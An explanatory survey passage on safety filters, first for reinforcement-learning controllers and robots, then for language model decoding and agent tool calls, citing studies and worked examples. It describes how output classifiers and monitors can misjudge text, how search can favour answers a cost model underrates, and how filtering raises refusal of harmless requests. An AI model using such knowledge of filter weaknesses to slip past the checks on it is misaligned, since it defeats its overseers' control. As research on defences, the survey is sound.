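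Stolz, Eichelbeck and Althoff also made sampling faster. The simplest way to draw from a truncated distribution is to keep drawing from the original until an action is permitted. *Efficient Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Acceptance-Rejection Method and Augmented MDPs* (Hung, Sun and Hsieh, 2025) uses this approach and trains the agent to propose mostly permitted actions. When only 2.3% of proposals are permitted, it takes 44 attempts on average and has no upper limit, so a controller with a deadline may not get an action in time. Stolz et al. stop after 100 attempts and switch to the random walk, which in this example would happen about one time in ten.

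## Training with the safety filter in place

A filter changes what an agent's actions do, so a policy that works well without a filter may work badly with one. Suppose a delivery robot trains without a filter and learns a short cut across a lawn that it must not enter. If an engineer then adds a filter, the robot drives to the edge of the lawn and stops, because it never had a reason to learn the path around it. Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, point out that projecting a policy's actions does not in general give the best safe policy if the learning algorithm ignored the projection. In a test of *FAITH*, a simulated car had to drive fast around a circle without crossing the walls. Its average return was 19.2 when the policy had trained through the filter and 9.0 when it had not.

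Engineers can avoid this problem by keeping the filter on during training, but many researchers have suspected that this hinders learning or limits what the agent can achieve. Oh and colleagues prove that a good enough filter leaves the best achievable performance unchanged. Markgraf and colleagues show why an agent may still fail to reach that performance.

### Why the optimum stays the same

Oh and colleagues want the policy with the highest expected return among those that never enter a failure state. Let Ω* be the largest control-invariant set that contains no failure state. In a state s in Ω*, the safe actions are those after which every possible next state is also in Ω*. A perfect filter φ meets two conditions:

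- φ(s, a) is a safe action for every proposal a.
- φ(s, a) = a whenever a is already safe.

In the filtered decision process, this filter is part of the environment. The agent can still propose any action a, but the reward and next state are those of the filtered action φ(s, a). In the previous section's example, a drone could accelerate upwards at no more than 0.9 m/s². With projection, proposals of 0.9, 1.2 and 1.5 m/s² would all have the same effect as 0.9, and the agent would learn this the same way it learns about gravity.

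According to the theorem, an agent in this process stays in Ω* throughout training, whatever actions it proposes. The process is an ordinary Markov decision process, so an algorithm that provably converges on such processes also converges here, as long as its usual conditions, such as sufficient exploration, still hold. If a policy's return is within ε of the best in the filtered process, its return is also within ε of the best safe policy's when it runs behind the same filter.

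The proof compares two equations. The best achievable return V from a state satisfies

V(s) = max over safe a of { r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] }

in the original problem, where E is the average over possible next states s′, and

V(s) = max over all a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E[V(s′)] }

in the filtered one, where s′ now follows from φ(s, a). The first condition on the filter means that φ(s, a) is always safe. The second means that the agent can obtain any safe action by proposing it. The two maxima therefore range over the same set of executed actions, and the equations are identical.

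Such an equation has only one bounded solution. If the largest difference between two bounded solutions is D, substituting both into the right-hand side shows that D is at most γD. Since γ is below 1, D must be zero. The best return is therefore the same in both problems. A policy in the filtered process also earns exactly what its filtered actions would earn in the original environment, which gives the result for policies within ε of the best.

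The proof holds whichever safe action the filter substitutes. Projection and a fallback policy therefore have the same optimum if they use the same safety test. Random replacement does too, because the average return of several safe actions cannot exceed that of the best one. The differences that Krasowski and colleagues found between these methods on the quadrotor must therefore come from how the agents learned. Their box-shaped mask is an exception because it removed some safe actions, which could lower the optimum.

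### A filter that intervenes only when it must

The second condition is hard to meet. If the drone's filter rejected every acceleration above 0.5 m/s², the agent could never use the range from 0.5 to 0.9, and the maximum in the second equation would cover fewer actions. Most of the filters in earlier sections are somewhat cautious in this way, because they enlarge obstacles, assume the worst disturbance or use a small terminal set. With such a filter, the agent can at most learn the best policy that the filter allows.

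*FAITH* shows the effect on a simple task whose best safe policy is known. A point moves along a line and must stay within 1 unit of the centre, but its reward is highest 2 units from the centre. The best safe policy is therefore to reach the edge of the safe region as quickly as possible while still being able to stop there. A policy trained behind an exact filter scored −219.40, nearly matching the optimal controller's −219.37. Another filter used a simplified barrier that ignored the limit on acceleration. Its return was −241.39 with a cautious setting, 10% worse than optimal. A looser setting raised the return to −187.46, but the point left the safe region in every episode.

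The theorem compares the filtered agent with the best safe policy, which may earn less reward than an unsafe one. In another *FAITH* test, a simulated humanoid robot had to walk while staying out of areas reserved for people. Without a filter, the robot scored 2,428 but stayed out of those areas in only 80.4% of episodes. With the learned filter, it scored 2,365 and stayed out in 99.95%. Some or all of that 3% loss may be unavoidable for any method that keeps the robot out of those areas.

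The theorem also requires every episode to start in Ω* and the filter to stay the same. If an engineer improves the filter during training, the agent faces a new decision process and has to adapt.

### Learning where safety ends

A perfect filter needs Ω*. Oh and colleagues approximated it with neural networks, using a method called reachability analysis. It starts from a safety margin g(s), such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, which is negative when the agent has failed. The safety value V(s) is the smallest margin that will ever occur if the agent does its best to stay safe from now on. For a system without random disturbances, it satisfies

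V(s) = min{ g(s), max over a of V(s′) }

Here s′ is the state after action a. The braking car from the first section, 9 m from a wall and moving at 10 m/s, has a margin of 9 m but a safety value of −1 m, because it needs 10 m to stop. The states with non-negative safety values make up Ω*.

Oh and colleagues used test tasks with 40 and 72 sensor inputs, far too many to solve this equation on a grid. They instead trained a fallback policy and an estimate of the safety value by reinforcement learning in a simulator, which took 2 million steps. They used these to build two filters, which both replace a rejected action with the fallback policy's action.

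The value filter accepts or rejects a proposed action based on the learned safety value. The rollout filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and accepts the action only if the robot comes safely to a near standstill. Errors in the learned value can make the value filter accept an unsafe action, whereas a poor fallback policy only makes the rollout filter more restrictive, as with the backup policy in PS2-RL.

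*FAITH* uses the same kind of learned value for states where no safe action exists, which the theorem doesn't cover. In those states, its filter chooses the action with the least predicted harm. When a strong push made the humanoid robot likely to fall into a reserved area, the robot gave up its balance and fell the other way. With this filter, the robot stayed out of the area in 85.5% of test episodes, compared with 84.5% for the best conventional barrier filter, but its average return was about 30% lower.

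### A small car among pillars

Oh and colleagues tested their filters on a simulated two-wheeled car from Safety Gymnasium, a collection of standard tasks for safe reinforcement learning. In the Goal task, the car had to reach a fixed point in a walled square with four pillars. In the Circle task, it had to drive as fast as possible along a circle inside a walled square. They trained each method five times, with 100,000 steps per run for Goal and 150,000 for Circle. The filtered agents used SAC, one of the algorithms from the quadrotor benchmark.

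No violations occurred in any run with the rollout filter. The value filter allowed some, but fewer than SAC alone, whose only safety measure was to end the episode after a violation.

In the Goal task, both filtered agents earned about the same return as SAC alone. In the Circle task, the agent with the rollout filter learned much faster than the others and reached a clearly higher return, while the agent with the value filter earned about the same as SAC alone. Oh and colleagues suggest that differences between the tasks explain this. Driving faster around the circle makes hitting a wall more likely, so the filter removes many useless attempts. In the Goal task, the direct route often has no obstacles.

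These results fit the theorem but don't test it closely, because nobody knows the best safe return in either task. The violation counts also exclude the 2 million steps used to train the fallback policy, which probably included many collisions. The rollout filter could predict with the same simulator the car drove in, whereas a real robot's model would contain errors.

### What a limit on average cost permits

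The team also compared the filters with Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), a method without a filter that Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017. CPO trains the policy to earn as much reward as possible while keeping average cost within a limit, which is the weakest of the guarantees in the first section. Each update changes the policy only slightly, so that the algorithm can estimate the effect on reward and cost from recent experience.

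A policy can earn more by using up the whole limit. Suppose a fast route earns 10 points and causes a crash on 2% of trips, while a slow route earns 8 and never causes one. If the limit is an average of one crash per hundred trips, the best policy reaches it by taking the fast route on half of all trips, and earns 9 points on average. With a limit of zero, only the slow route would be allowed, but CPO would still have to learn from crashes how dangerous the fast route is.

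CPO had the most violations of any method in the Goal task and the second most, after SAC alone, in the Circle task. Its return was far lower after the same number of steps. With longer training, it caught up with the other methods in the Goal task and with SAC alone in the Circle task. Part of the gap may be due to CPO's different learning algorithm and smaller networks, which had 64 neurons per layer instead of 256. Comparing the filtered agent with SAC alone is fairer because both used the same algorithm.

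Other constrained methods adjust the penalty for violations during training, raising it when the policy breaks the limit too often. *FAITH* criticises such methods because safety and reward can push the same policy in opposite directions. On the task with the moving point, one of these methods gave very different results from run to run. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) could not get either CPO or the linear safety layer of Dalal and colleagues to converge on their drone tasks.

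### Many proposals, one executed action

The theorem guarantees that a good policy exists in the filtered process, but the agent still has to find it. Markgraf and colleagues studied a difficulty they call action aliasing, in which projection turns many proposed actions into the same executed action.

Suppose a robot chooses a forward speed x and a sideways speed y, and a nearby wall limits x to 1 m/s. The safety filter changes proposals of (1.5, 0.5), (2, 0.5) and (3, 0.5) to (1, 0.5). All three lead to the same next state and reward, so the agent cannot learn from these outcomes that the first proposal was closer to the limit than the last.

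This matters because of the way many algorithms improve a policy. TD3, for example, trains a second network, the critic, to estimate Q(s, a), the total reward that will follow from taking action a in state s. It then calculates the critic's slope, which shows how the estimate changes with each part of the action, and adjusts the policy's proposals in the direction that raises the estimate.

Suppose the best action is (0.6, 0.2), well inside the limit, and the true value of an executed action is

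Q = −(x − 0.6)² − (y − 0.2)²

The policy currently proposes (2, 0.5). Without a filter, the slope is −2 × 1.4 = −2.8 for the forward speed and −2 × 0.3 = −0.6 for the sideways speed. Both slopes are negative, so the policy would reduce both speeds and approach the best action.

With the filter in the environment, every forward speed above 1 has the same value as 1. An accurate critic therefore has a slope of 0 for forward speed and −0.6 for sideways speed, so the policy corrects only its sideways speed and ends up proposing (2, 0.2). The filter executes (1, 0.2), which keeps the robot safe but permanently too fast. This action has a value of −0.16, compared with 0 for the best action.

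If the filter also limited the sideways speed to 0.3 m/s, the proposal of (2, 0.5) would become (1, 0.3), and both slopes would be zero. A fallback policy has a similar effect even with a single limit, because it replaces every rejected proposal in a given state with the same action.

### Sending the slope through the filter

An alternative is to treat the filter as the last layer of the policy. The critic then evaluates only executed actions, and the algorithm calculates how changing the proposed action would change the executed one. OptLayer and the safety layer of Dalal and colleagues both allow this.

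In the example, the critic's slope at the executed action (1, 0.5) is −0.8 for the forward speed and −0.6 for the sideways speed, so the critic correctly gives slower speeds a higher value. But to work out how to change the proposed action, the algorithm must multiply each slope by the filter's sensitivity. Changing the proposed forward speed from 2 to 1.9 still gives an executed speed of 1, so the forward sensitivity is 0. The sideways speed passes through unchanged, so its sensitivity is 1. The products are 0 and −0.6, the same as before, and the policy again stops at (2, 0.2).

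The two arrangements differ when the critic is inaccurate. A neural network tends to smooth out the bend at x = 1, so a critic trained on proposals may slope slightly downwards beyond the limit, and this error helps the policy. When the filter is part of the policy, the sensitivity is exactly zero regardless of the critic, so Markgraf and colleagues expected aliasing to do more harm in this arrangement.

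They illustrated the problem with a single state of a simulated quadrotor, in which the best action was permitted. After 50 updates, the policy had reached that action without a filter, but not with a filter in the environment or the policy. In a second illustration, a robot had to pass an obstacle, and the best permitted action was on the boundary. With the filter in the environment, the policy proposed a forbidden action, but projection turned it into the best permitted one, so aliasing did no harm. With the filter in the policy, learning stopped at a corner of the permitted set.

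None of this contradicts Oh and colleagues' theorem, which concerns the optimum, because aliasing affects how training approaches it. In the filtered process, proposing (0.6, 0.2) still earns more than proposing (2, 0.2), so the policy in the example has not reached the optimum. Markgraf and colleagues also prove that the best return is the same whether the filter is in the environment or in the policy. However, an algorithm that follows the slope can stop wherever the slope is zero, and convergence proofs rarely cover neural networks with continuous actions.

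Aliasing matters even more when a simulator calculates the slope of the reward directly, because no imperfect critic smooths it. Walter and colleagues, who train agents this way, want a filter to keep some sensitivity in every direction. The ray mask does this. If it scaled forward speeds of 0 to 3 m/s down to 0 to 1 m/s, proposals of 2 and 1.9 m/s would become 0.67 and 0.63 m/s, and the agent could learn from the difference. But the mask also changes safe proposals, which conflicts with their aim of intervening as little as possible.

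### Restoring the slope with penalties

The usual remedy is to subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with the correction, such as w‖p − a‖² for a proposal p and an executed action a. In the example with w = 0.5, the proposal (2, 0.5) loses 0.5 points, and the penalty contributes a slope of −1 with respect to forward speed, which moves the proposal back towards the limit. The constant penalty in Krasowski and colleagues' benchmark is less informative because it lowers the value of all forbidden proposals equally, leaving the critic's estimates flat across them.

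This penalty doesn't, in theory, change the best achievable behaviour, because an agent can always avoid it by proposing the permitted action directly. But many policies choose actions with some random variation. If the best action is on the boundary of the permitted set, some proposals will fall outside it and incur the penalty, so the agent has an incentive to stay further from the boundary than necessary.

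When the filter is part of the policy, a penalty on the reward cannot restore a sensitivity that has fallen to zero. Researchers have instead added the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions to the policy's training loss. This pulls forbidden proposals to the edge of the permitted set but not inside it, and it does not account for later corrections. Markgraf and colleagues propose a penalty critic, a second critic that estimates all future penalties that follow from a proposal. Its slope reaches the policy without passing through the filter. In their illustrations, this brought the policy's proposals inside the permitted set when the best action was there.

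### Four tasks and two learners

Markgraf and colleagues compared these options on four simulated tasks. Three were versions of the pendulum, quadrotor and seeker tasks from the previous section. In the fourth, an agent controlled a building's battery and heat pump to keep the temperature comfortable and the electricity bill low. They trained each agent seven times and tried four penalty weights. The table gives average returns for TD3, where values closer to zero are better. The columns with a penalty, distance term or penalty critic show the result for the best of the four weights.

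| Task | In environment | In environment, penalty | In policy | In policy, distance term | In policy, penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Seeker | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Building energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without any remedy, placing the filter in the policy gave clearly worse results than placing it in the environment in every task except the pendulum, and some training runs never converged. With a distance term or penalty critic, it did as well or better. The penalty critic did better on three tasks, but the distance term did better on the seeker, whose best actions are usually on the boundary. The results for all the remedies are somewhat optimistic because the best of four weights was chosen afterwards, and returns varied widely between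 runs.

The penalty greatly reduced how often the filter acted. On the quadrotor, the filter in the environment corrected TD3 an average of 194 times per episode without a penalty and 46 times with the largest one. In the building task, the larger penalties eliminated corrections but lowered the return.

The second algorithm, A2C, samples its actions from a distribution. It learns the value of each state rather than of each action. Its updates depend on the probability of the proposed action and the rewards that follow, not on the filter's sensitivity. Markgraf and colleagues prove that A2C therefore learns the same policy whether the filter is in the environment or in the policy, and their experiments without remedies confirmed this.

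A2C can still suffer from aliasing. On the pendulum, the filter corrected it 170 times per episode, and its average return was −177.1. A penalty with a weight of 0.5 improved the return to −24.6, but a weight of 2 improved it only to −156.4. Adding the distance term instead gave about −7 to −8 at every weight. On the quadrotor, the best penalty improved the return from −66.1 to −50.3.

On the seeker, every penalty made A2C worse. The return fell from −19.5 without a penalty to −22.0 with the smallest and −56.1 with the largest. Corrections, which the penalty is meant to reduce, rose from an average of 57 per episode to 100 in every episode. Markgraf and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of balancing safety against progress when the shortest route runs close to obstacles.

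Placing the filter in the policy also takes more computing time, because the algorithm has to differentiate the solution of an optimisation problem at each update. With TD3, training took about 3.6 times as long on the seeker, 5 to 6 times on the pendulum, and 9 to 12.5 times on the other two tasks. Adding a penalty to the reward took no extra time. An engineer could reasonably start with the filter in the environment, try a few penalty weights, and move the filter into the policy only if the results are still poor.

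### When the policy and the filter fight each other

Frequent corrections can also make a robot's movements rough. Suppose a drone has to follow a path that runs slightly outside its permitted area. A policy that doesn't account for the filter keeps tilting the drone outwards, and the filter keeps tilting it back. Each correction brings the drone far enough inside for the filter to accept the next outward command, so the drone shakes along the boundary, which engineers call chattering. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a related problem, in which frequent or large corrections take a robot far from its intended path.

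Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues studied this with a predictive safety filter and a simulated quadrotor with 12 state variables. The quadrotor had to fly a figure-eight whose ends lay outside its permitted area. A PPO policy trained without a filter or penalty scored 222 out of a possible 250 points when it flew without the filter, but it broke the limits. With the filter on, it scored 200.

The team then trained the policy with the filter on, penalised the squared size of each correction, and started every episode in a state from which the filter could find a safe plan. With a penalty weight of 1, the policy earned 214 points with the filter on, and a measure of how abruptly its commands changed fell from 16.4 to 7.5. With a weight of 10, the policy earned 211 points and the measure fell to 3.8.

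Training without the filter still achieved much of this improvement. A policy trained with an ordinary penalty for violations earned 210 points when it later ran behind the filter, with a command change of 4.7. But it broke a limit in 67% of its training steps, compared with 0.2% for the policies trained with the filter. These few violations occurred because the team allowed the filter to break a state constraint, at a penalty, when it could not find a plan.

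The penalty weight also affected how much the policy depended on the filter. The policy trained with a weight of 1 earned only 31 points without the filter, so it depended on the filter as Yang and colleagues' navigation agent did. The policy trained with a weight of 10 still earned 211 points without the filter, although it sometimes broke the limits.

Each training step took about five times as long with the filter. The agent needed only 40% as many steps to pass 200 points, so reaching that score in this simulator still took roughly twice as long. The reduction in steps would matter more on a real robot, where steps are slow or costly.

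*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) also trains and deploys its policies with the same filter, so that they learn to avoid unnecessary corrections. Changing the filter is another way to reduce chattering. When testing the trained policies, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues had the filter minimise the expected correction at the next step as well as the current one, so that it could make a small change early instead of a larger one later.

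### Flights with a real drone

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues repeated the comparison on a Crazyflie 2.0, a small quadrotor. They trained the policies in a more detailed simulator and then flew each one five times around a horizontal figure-eight with the filter on. The highest possible return was 375.

| Training | Return in flight | Change in commands | Training steps with a violation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
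| No filter, no penalty | 263.5 | 237 | 47.7 |
| No filter, penalty for violations | 311.7 | 144 | 14.3 |
| Filter, correction weight 0.1 | 314.2 | 235 | 11.9 |
| Filter, correction weight 1 | 316.1 | 200 | 6.3 |
| Filter, correction weight 10 | 305.5 | 154 | 2.7 |

Training with the filter raised the return by up to 20% over training with neither a filter nor a penalty, but by only 1.4% over training with an ordinary penalty. The policy with the highest return gave much rougher commands than the one trained with the ordinary penalty. With a correction weight of 10, the commands were almost as smooth, but the return was slightly lower. In these flights, training with the ordinary penalty prepared the policy for the filter about as well as training with the filter did.

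The clearer benefit was again fewer violations during training, although some still occurred. The simulator added random noise and varied the drone's properties, and the filter could again break its limits at a penalty. The filter also allowed for model errors only up to 0.052, the average error plus three standard deviations. The largest error the team measured was 0.127, but the team didn't use it as the bound because it came from a few outliers.

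## Constraining a language model's output as it is generated

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, then samples a token from that distribution. In the terms of the earlier sections, the model is the policy, the next token is the action, and the state is the prompt plus the text so far.

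Constraining a language model's output is easier than controlling a robot in two ways. Adding a token to a text always gives the same longer text, so the filter doesn't need to estimate the effect of an action. The filter can also delete tokens before anyone reads them. But the constraint is harder to specify, because nobody has a formula for whether a text is harmful, whereas a program can measure a robot's distance from a wall. Most of the methods below therefore use a classifier, a neural network trained to score texts.

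### A barrier made from a classifier

Miyaoka and Inoue (2024), in *CBF-LLM*, made an early attempt. They used a classifier's score h(x) for a text x as a control barrier function, positive for acceptable texts and negative for the rest. Their filter allows a token only if

h(x + token) ≥ (1 − α)·h(x)

where α is between 0 and 1. With α = 1, the filter blocks only tokens that make the score negative. With a smaller α, it also blocks tokens that lower the score too quickly.

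Suppose a user asks how to get rid of a wasps' nest, and the answer so far, "You could", has a score of 0.5. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Next token | Model's probability | Score after the token | Filtered probability, α = 1 | Filtered probability, α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| burn | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| spray | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.6 | 0 |
| call | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1 |

Filtering out blocked tokens is action masking. Miyaoka and Inoue (2025) prove in *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models* that it is also a projection. Of all the distributions that exclude the blocked tokens, the filtered one differs least from the model's own, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. This divergence equals minus the logarithm of the allowed tokens' total original probability. In this example, the divergence is 0.69 for α = 1 and 1.61 for α = 0.3.

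In the first experiment, Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, continued one sentence about becoming a good researcher. A sentiment classifier supplied the score, and the aim was to keep the text positive. The filter rejected an average of 210 tokens per continuation with α = 1, 138 with α = 0.8 and 162 with α = 0.3. Miyaoka and Inoue concluded that the barrier condition reduces intervention. Their second experiment, with 50 openings from Reddit, doesn't clearly support this. The filter rejected 368 tokens with α = 1, fewer at two of the four intermediate settings, and more at the other two.

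In that second experiment, another language model rated the texts' positiveness and naturalness from 0 to 1. With α between 0.2 and 1, the filter raised positiveness from 0.24 to between 0.35 and 0.39, and naturalness fell slightly, from 0.38 to between 0.33 and 0.36. Each token took about 0.14 seconds instead of 0.11. With α = 0, which never lets the score fall, positiveness reached 0.66, but one text ended in a string of hashtags and each token took 0.55 seconds.

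The classifier was trained on complete texts, and Miyaoka and Inoue acknowledge that it may misjudge unfinished ones. A sentence that begins "You are clumsy, but" could still end as a compliment. For this reason, they also tried a version that checks only after every three tokens. The classifier can misjudge complete sentences too. In the first experiment, the filter with α = 1 allowed a continuation that ended "The world is too great and your work is too tiny."

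### A safety budget that runs down

*CBF-LLM* looks only one token ahead. *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (2025) criticises it and similar methods for reacting late or using too limited a description of the state. *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) describes InferenceGuard, which adds a record of past harm to the state and can also predict future harm.

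Each answer starts with a safety budget of 10. A cost model, which is a neural network trained to score harmfulness, assigns a cost c to new text, and the remaining budget z becomes

z′ = (z − c)/γ

where γ is a discount factor of 0.999. Including z in the state turns a limit on total cost into a state constraint, as the remaining charge did for the electric car in the first section. The limit applies to every answer, so it is stricter than a limit on average cost.

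InferenceGuard extends the answer in blocks of 32 tokens, up to 128 tokens. In the main experiments, it generated 128 candidate blocks at each step, scored them and kept the best quarter to continue from. A candidate that has used up the budget receives a very large penalty, and the others are ranked by helpfulness. An optional critic, a network with 0.7 billion parameters, takes the language model's internal state and the remaining budget as input. It predicts how helpful the finished answer will be and the chance that it will stay within the budget. If that chance is 50% or less, the candidate also receives the penalty.

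This example uses single-token blocks so that the reader can follow one step by hand. In it, the answer "You could" has 4 points of budget left. The numbers are again invented, and the table ignores the discount.

| Candidate | Cost | Budget left | Chance of finishing within budget | Predicted helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| burn | 5 | −1 | 0% | 9 |
| spray | 1 | 3 | 40% | 8 |
| call | 0 | 4 | 90% | 7 |

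"Burn" exceeds the budget. "Spray" doesn't, but the critic predicts that the rest of the answer probably will, perhaps by recommending a dangerous chemical. InferenceGuard therefore ranks "call" highest, although the language model gave it the lowest probability of the three. Without the critic, InferenceGuard would have ranked "spray" highest. The language model's probabilities affect which candidates the search generates but not how it ranks them.

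If every candidate fails, the search generates a second set, in which tokens from the failed candidates are less likely to appear at the same positions. If these fail too, it continues with the best of them. The published algorithm has no fallback, such as a standard refusal, so it can still produce an answer that exceeds the budget.

### What "almost surely" depends on

Ji and colleagues prove that the best policy stays within the budget with probability 1. In the proof, they make the penalty for exceeding the budget infinite, so a policy can have a finite expected penalty only if its chance of exceeding the budget is zero.

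This requires that a safe policy exists and that the program finds the best one. A search through 128 candidates guarantees neither. The argument also requires that costs are never negative, so that the remaining budget cannot grow as text is generated. The average costs reported for one of the two test models are about −3, which suggests that the cost model's raw scores do not meet this condition.

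The team tested InferenceGuard on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with 3,400 test samples, many of them requests for harmful advice. The tests used Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training, and Beaver-7B-v3, which did. A separate reward model measured helpfulness. The table compares InferenceGuard with two simpler methods that use the same budget. Best-of-200 generates 200 complete answers and picks the most helpful one within the budget. Beam search works in blocks, as InferenceGuard does, but doesn't try again when every candidate fails.

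| Method | Alpaca: within budget (%) | Alpaca: reward | Alpaca: seconds | Beaver: within budget (%) | Beaver: reward | Beaver: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 29.5 | 6.15 | 1.1 | 75.9 | 5.83 | 1.2 |
| Best-of-200 | 60.1 | 7.51 | 58 | 97.8 | 9.01 | 58 |
| Beam search | 58.9 | 8.29 | 39 | 97.4 | 10.31 | 39 |
| InferenceGuard | 88.1 | 7.08 | 65 | 99.7 | 10.26 | 39 |
| InferenceGuard with critic | 91.0 | 6.81 | 71 | 100 | 10.27 | 39 |

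Best-of-200 is the closest comparison here to a filter that only accepts or rejects finished answers. With Beaver, it achieved most of the improvement in safety, so a model that usually answers safely may not need much more. With Alpaca, it found no acceptable answer for about 40% of prompts. If every Alpaca answer had a 29.5% chance of staying within the budget, 200 attempts would almost always include a success. The chance must therefore be close to zero for many prompts, and generating more answers helps little. Even with 500, only 65.7% of prompts had an acceptable one.

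Intervening during generation helps with such prompts, but tracking the budget doesn't seem to be the main reason, since beam search also tracked it and did no better than Best-of-200 on safety. InferenceGuard's large advantage over beam search seems to come mostly from the second attempt with different tokens. Both InferenceGuard and Best-of-200 take 30 to 65 times as long as generating a single answer.

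*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) combines helpfulness and harm into a single score, using a weight calculated from a small set of examples. Choosing among finished answers worked best of the run-time methods it tested. When the score guides generation token by token, the weight is a heuristic and doesn't guarantee that the constraint holds.

Other methods check the output several times per answer, but not at every token. *C-SafeGen* (2026) checks each claim during generation and goes back if one fails. *RBCBF* estimates where the risk began to build, returns to that point and corrects the token probabilities from there.

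### Changing the network's internal state

*BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) changes the model's hidden state instead of its token probabilities. The hidden state is a long list of numbers that the network computes from the text so far. A classifier trained on hidden states serves as the barrier. When it detects an unsafe state, a quadratic program finds the smallest change, in Euclidean distance, that satisfies the barrier condition. The log-sum-exp function can merge several classifiers into one barrier, which gives a closed-form correction. This correction took 2.4 milliseconds per corrected token, compared with 34 milliseconds for a general solver.

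Without the filter, 22.8% of the answers that Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model, gave to a set of harmful prompts were harmful. A barrier trained on one of 14 categories of harm reduced this to 4.7% on average, and all 14 together reduced it to 0.9%.

A larger α makes this filter stronger, whereas it made the robot's filter intervene later. This is because this filter acts only when the barrier is already negative, and α then sets how fast the barrier must rise. At the default of 0.01, the filter has to make up only about 1% of the shortfall per token. Raising α to 1 increased the share of harmless requests the model refused from 29% to 77% and lowered its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 56% to 38%.

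Tran and colleagues say the default setting preserves the model's usefulness. Their results support this for three of the four models, but Qwen2-1.5B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 24.9% to 13.0%.

### Does the method transfer from robotics?

A valid control barrier function is often hard to find for a robot, but less so for text. According to *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026), earlier work proved that a toxicity classifier is a valid control barrier function for almost every setting of a language model's weights, provided that the filter can control one extra token at the start of the text. This shows only that the filter can keep the classifier's score acceptable, and that score may still be wrong.

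Tran and colleagues label whole answers as safe or unsafe and give every token its answer's label. This introduces errors into the training data, because the harmless opening words of a dangerous answer count as unsafe.

Searching for high-scoring text can make the errors worse. InferenceGuard uses a cost model to pick from many candidates, so it tends to favour texts whose harm the model underestimates, much as BCOOLER may have favoured settings whose power use its networks underestimated. Ji and colleagues measured safety with the same cost model. The 100% for Beaver therefore means every answer scored within the budget, though people might still have found some harmful. A good score doesn't ensure a sensible answer either. When asked how to make someone doubt their own abilities, Alpaca with InferenceGuard and the critic replied that "there is no way to make someone else feel about themselves".

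In *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) keep the classifier's score a set distance from the toxicity threshold to allow for modelling errors. They tested this in simulations of a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The margin can compensate for small errors, but it doesn't help if the classifier gives a harmful text a very good score.

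The researchers accept much of this criticism. Tran and colleagues state that their guarantee covers hidden states, not the generated text, and depends on the learned barrier capturing the intended property. Ji and colleagues write that their method doesn't eliminate all risks and that they haven't yet established whether the guarantee holds when users try to get around it. They add that the costs can come from human feedback or a program that verifies answers. Miyaoka and Inoue think a good score for their filter is as hard to build as a good reward model for training. For them, the advantage of a filter is that engineers can change it or switch it off without retraining the language model.

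There is also no agreed measure of distance between texts. Kullback–Leibler divergence depends only on probabilities, so removing a token with a probability of 1% counts as a tiny change whether the token is a spelling variant or the word "not". Euclidean distance between hidden states has no obvious meaning for a reader. InferenceGuard uses no explicit distance and relies on drawing all its candidates from the original model. Small corrections at each token can also add up to a strange text. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) makes this point about programs, where constraints can lead to code that is valid but unlike anything common in the training data.

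Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, instead bound the probability of changing an answer that would have been safe anyway. Their filter removes tokens with a poor predicted safety value, and a single threshold sets the bound. An engineer can interpret this bound without measuring the distance between two texts.

### Tool calls

Language models also act as agents that use tools to send emails, edit files or transfer money. Some specifications for these actions need no classifier. A counter is enough to enforce a daily limit on transfers to each recipient, and a finite automaton can describe the permitted format of a command. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) presents a decoding method that guarantees the output follows such an automaton, but warns that a correctly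 formatted tool call can still be malicious.

*MENTOR* (2026) applies a shield to tool-using agents. Like the water tank's shield, it is derived from a game between the agent and its environment. One version changes token probabilities, but only within the names and arguments of tool calls. The shield makes decisions by fixed rules, but a second language model translates the task and the tools' outputs into the facts that the rules refer to, and this model can make mistakes.

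Other methods choose or remove actions based on their predicted results. *SafeMCP* (2026) predicts the state after a tool call and hides tools that could then cause irreversible harm. *LCO* (2026) asks a language model to pick the safest and most effective of several candidate actions, or none, and calls this constraint optimisation. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, train a filter to replace risky actions with safe ones instead of refusing to act. They tested it in simulated driving and online commerce.

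When doing nothing is safe, a simple gate that allows or blocks each call may be enough. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) examines the drawbacks of such a gate when a fallible judge has to recognise violations. Ray set thresholds for 23 judges so that each would provably miss at most 5% of violations on average, but every threshold blocked everything. This was because each half of the data contained only 17 or 18 violations, and the standard calculation needs at least 19 to certify a 5% miss rate for any gate that lets something through. With a target of 10%, one judge missed 1% of violations but blocked 78% of harmless requests.

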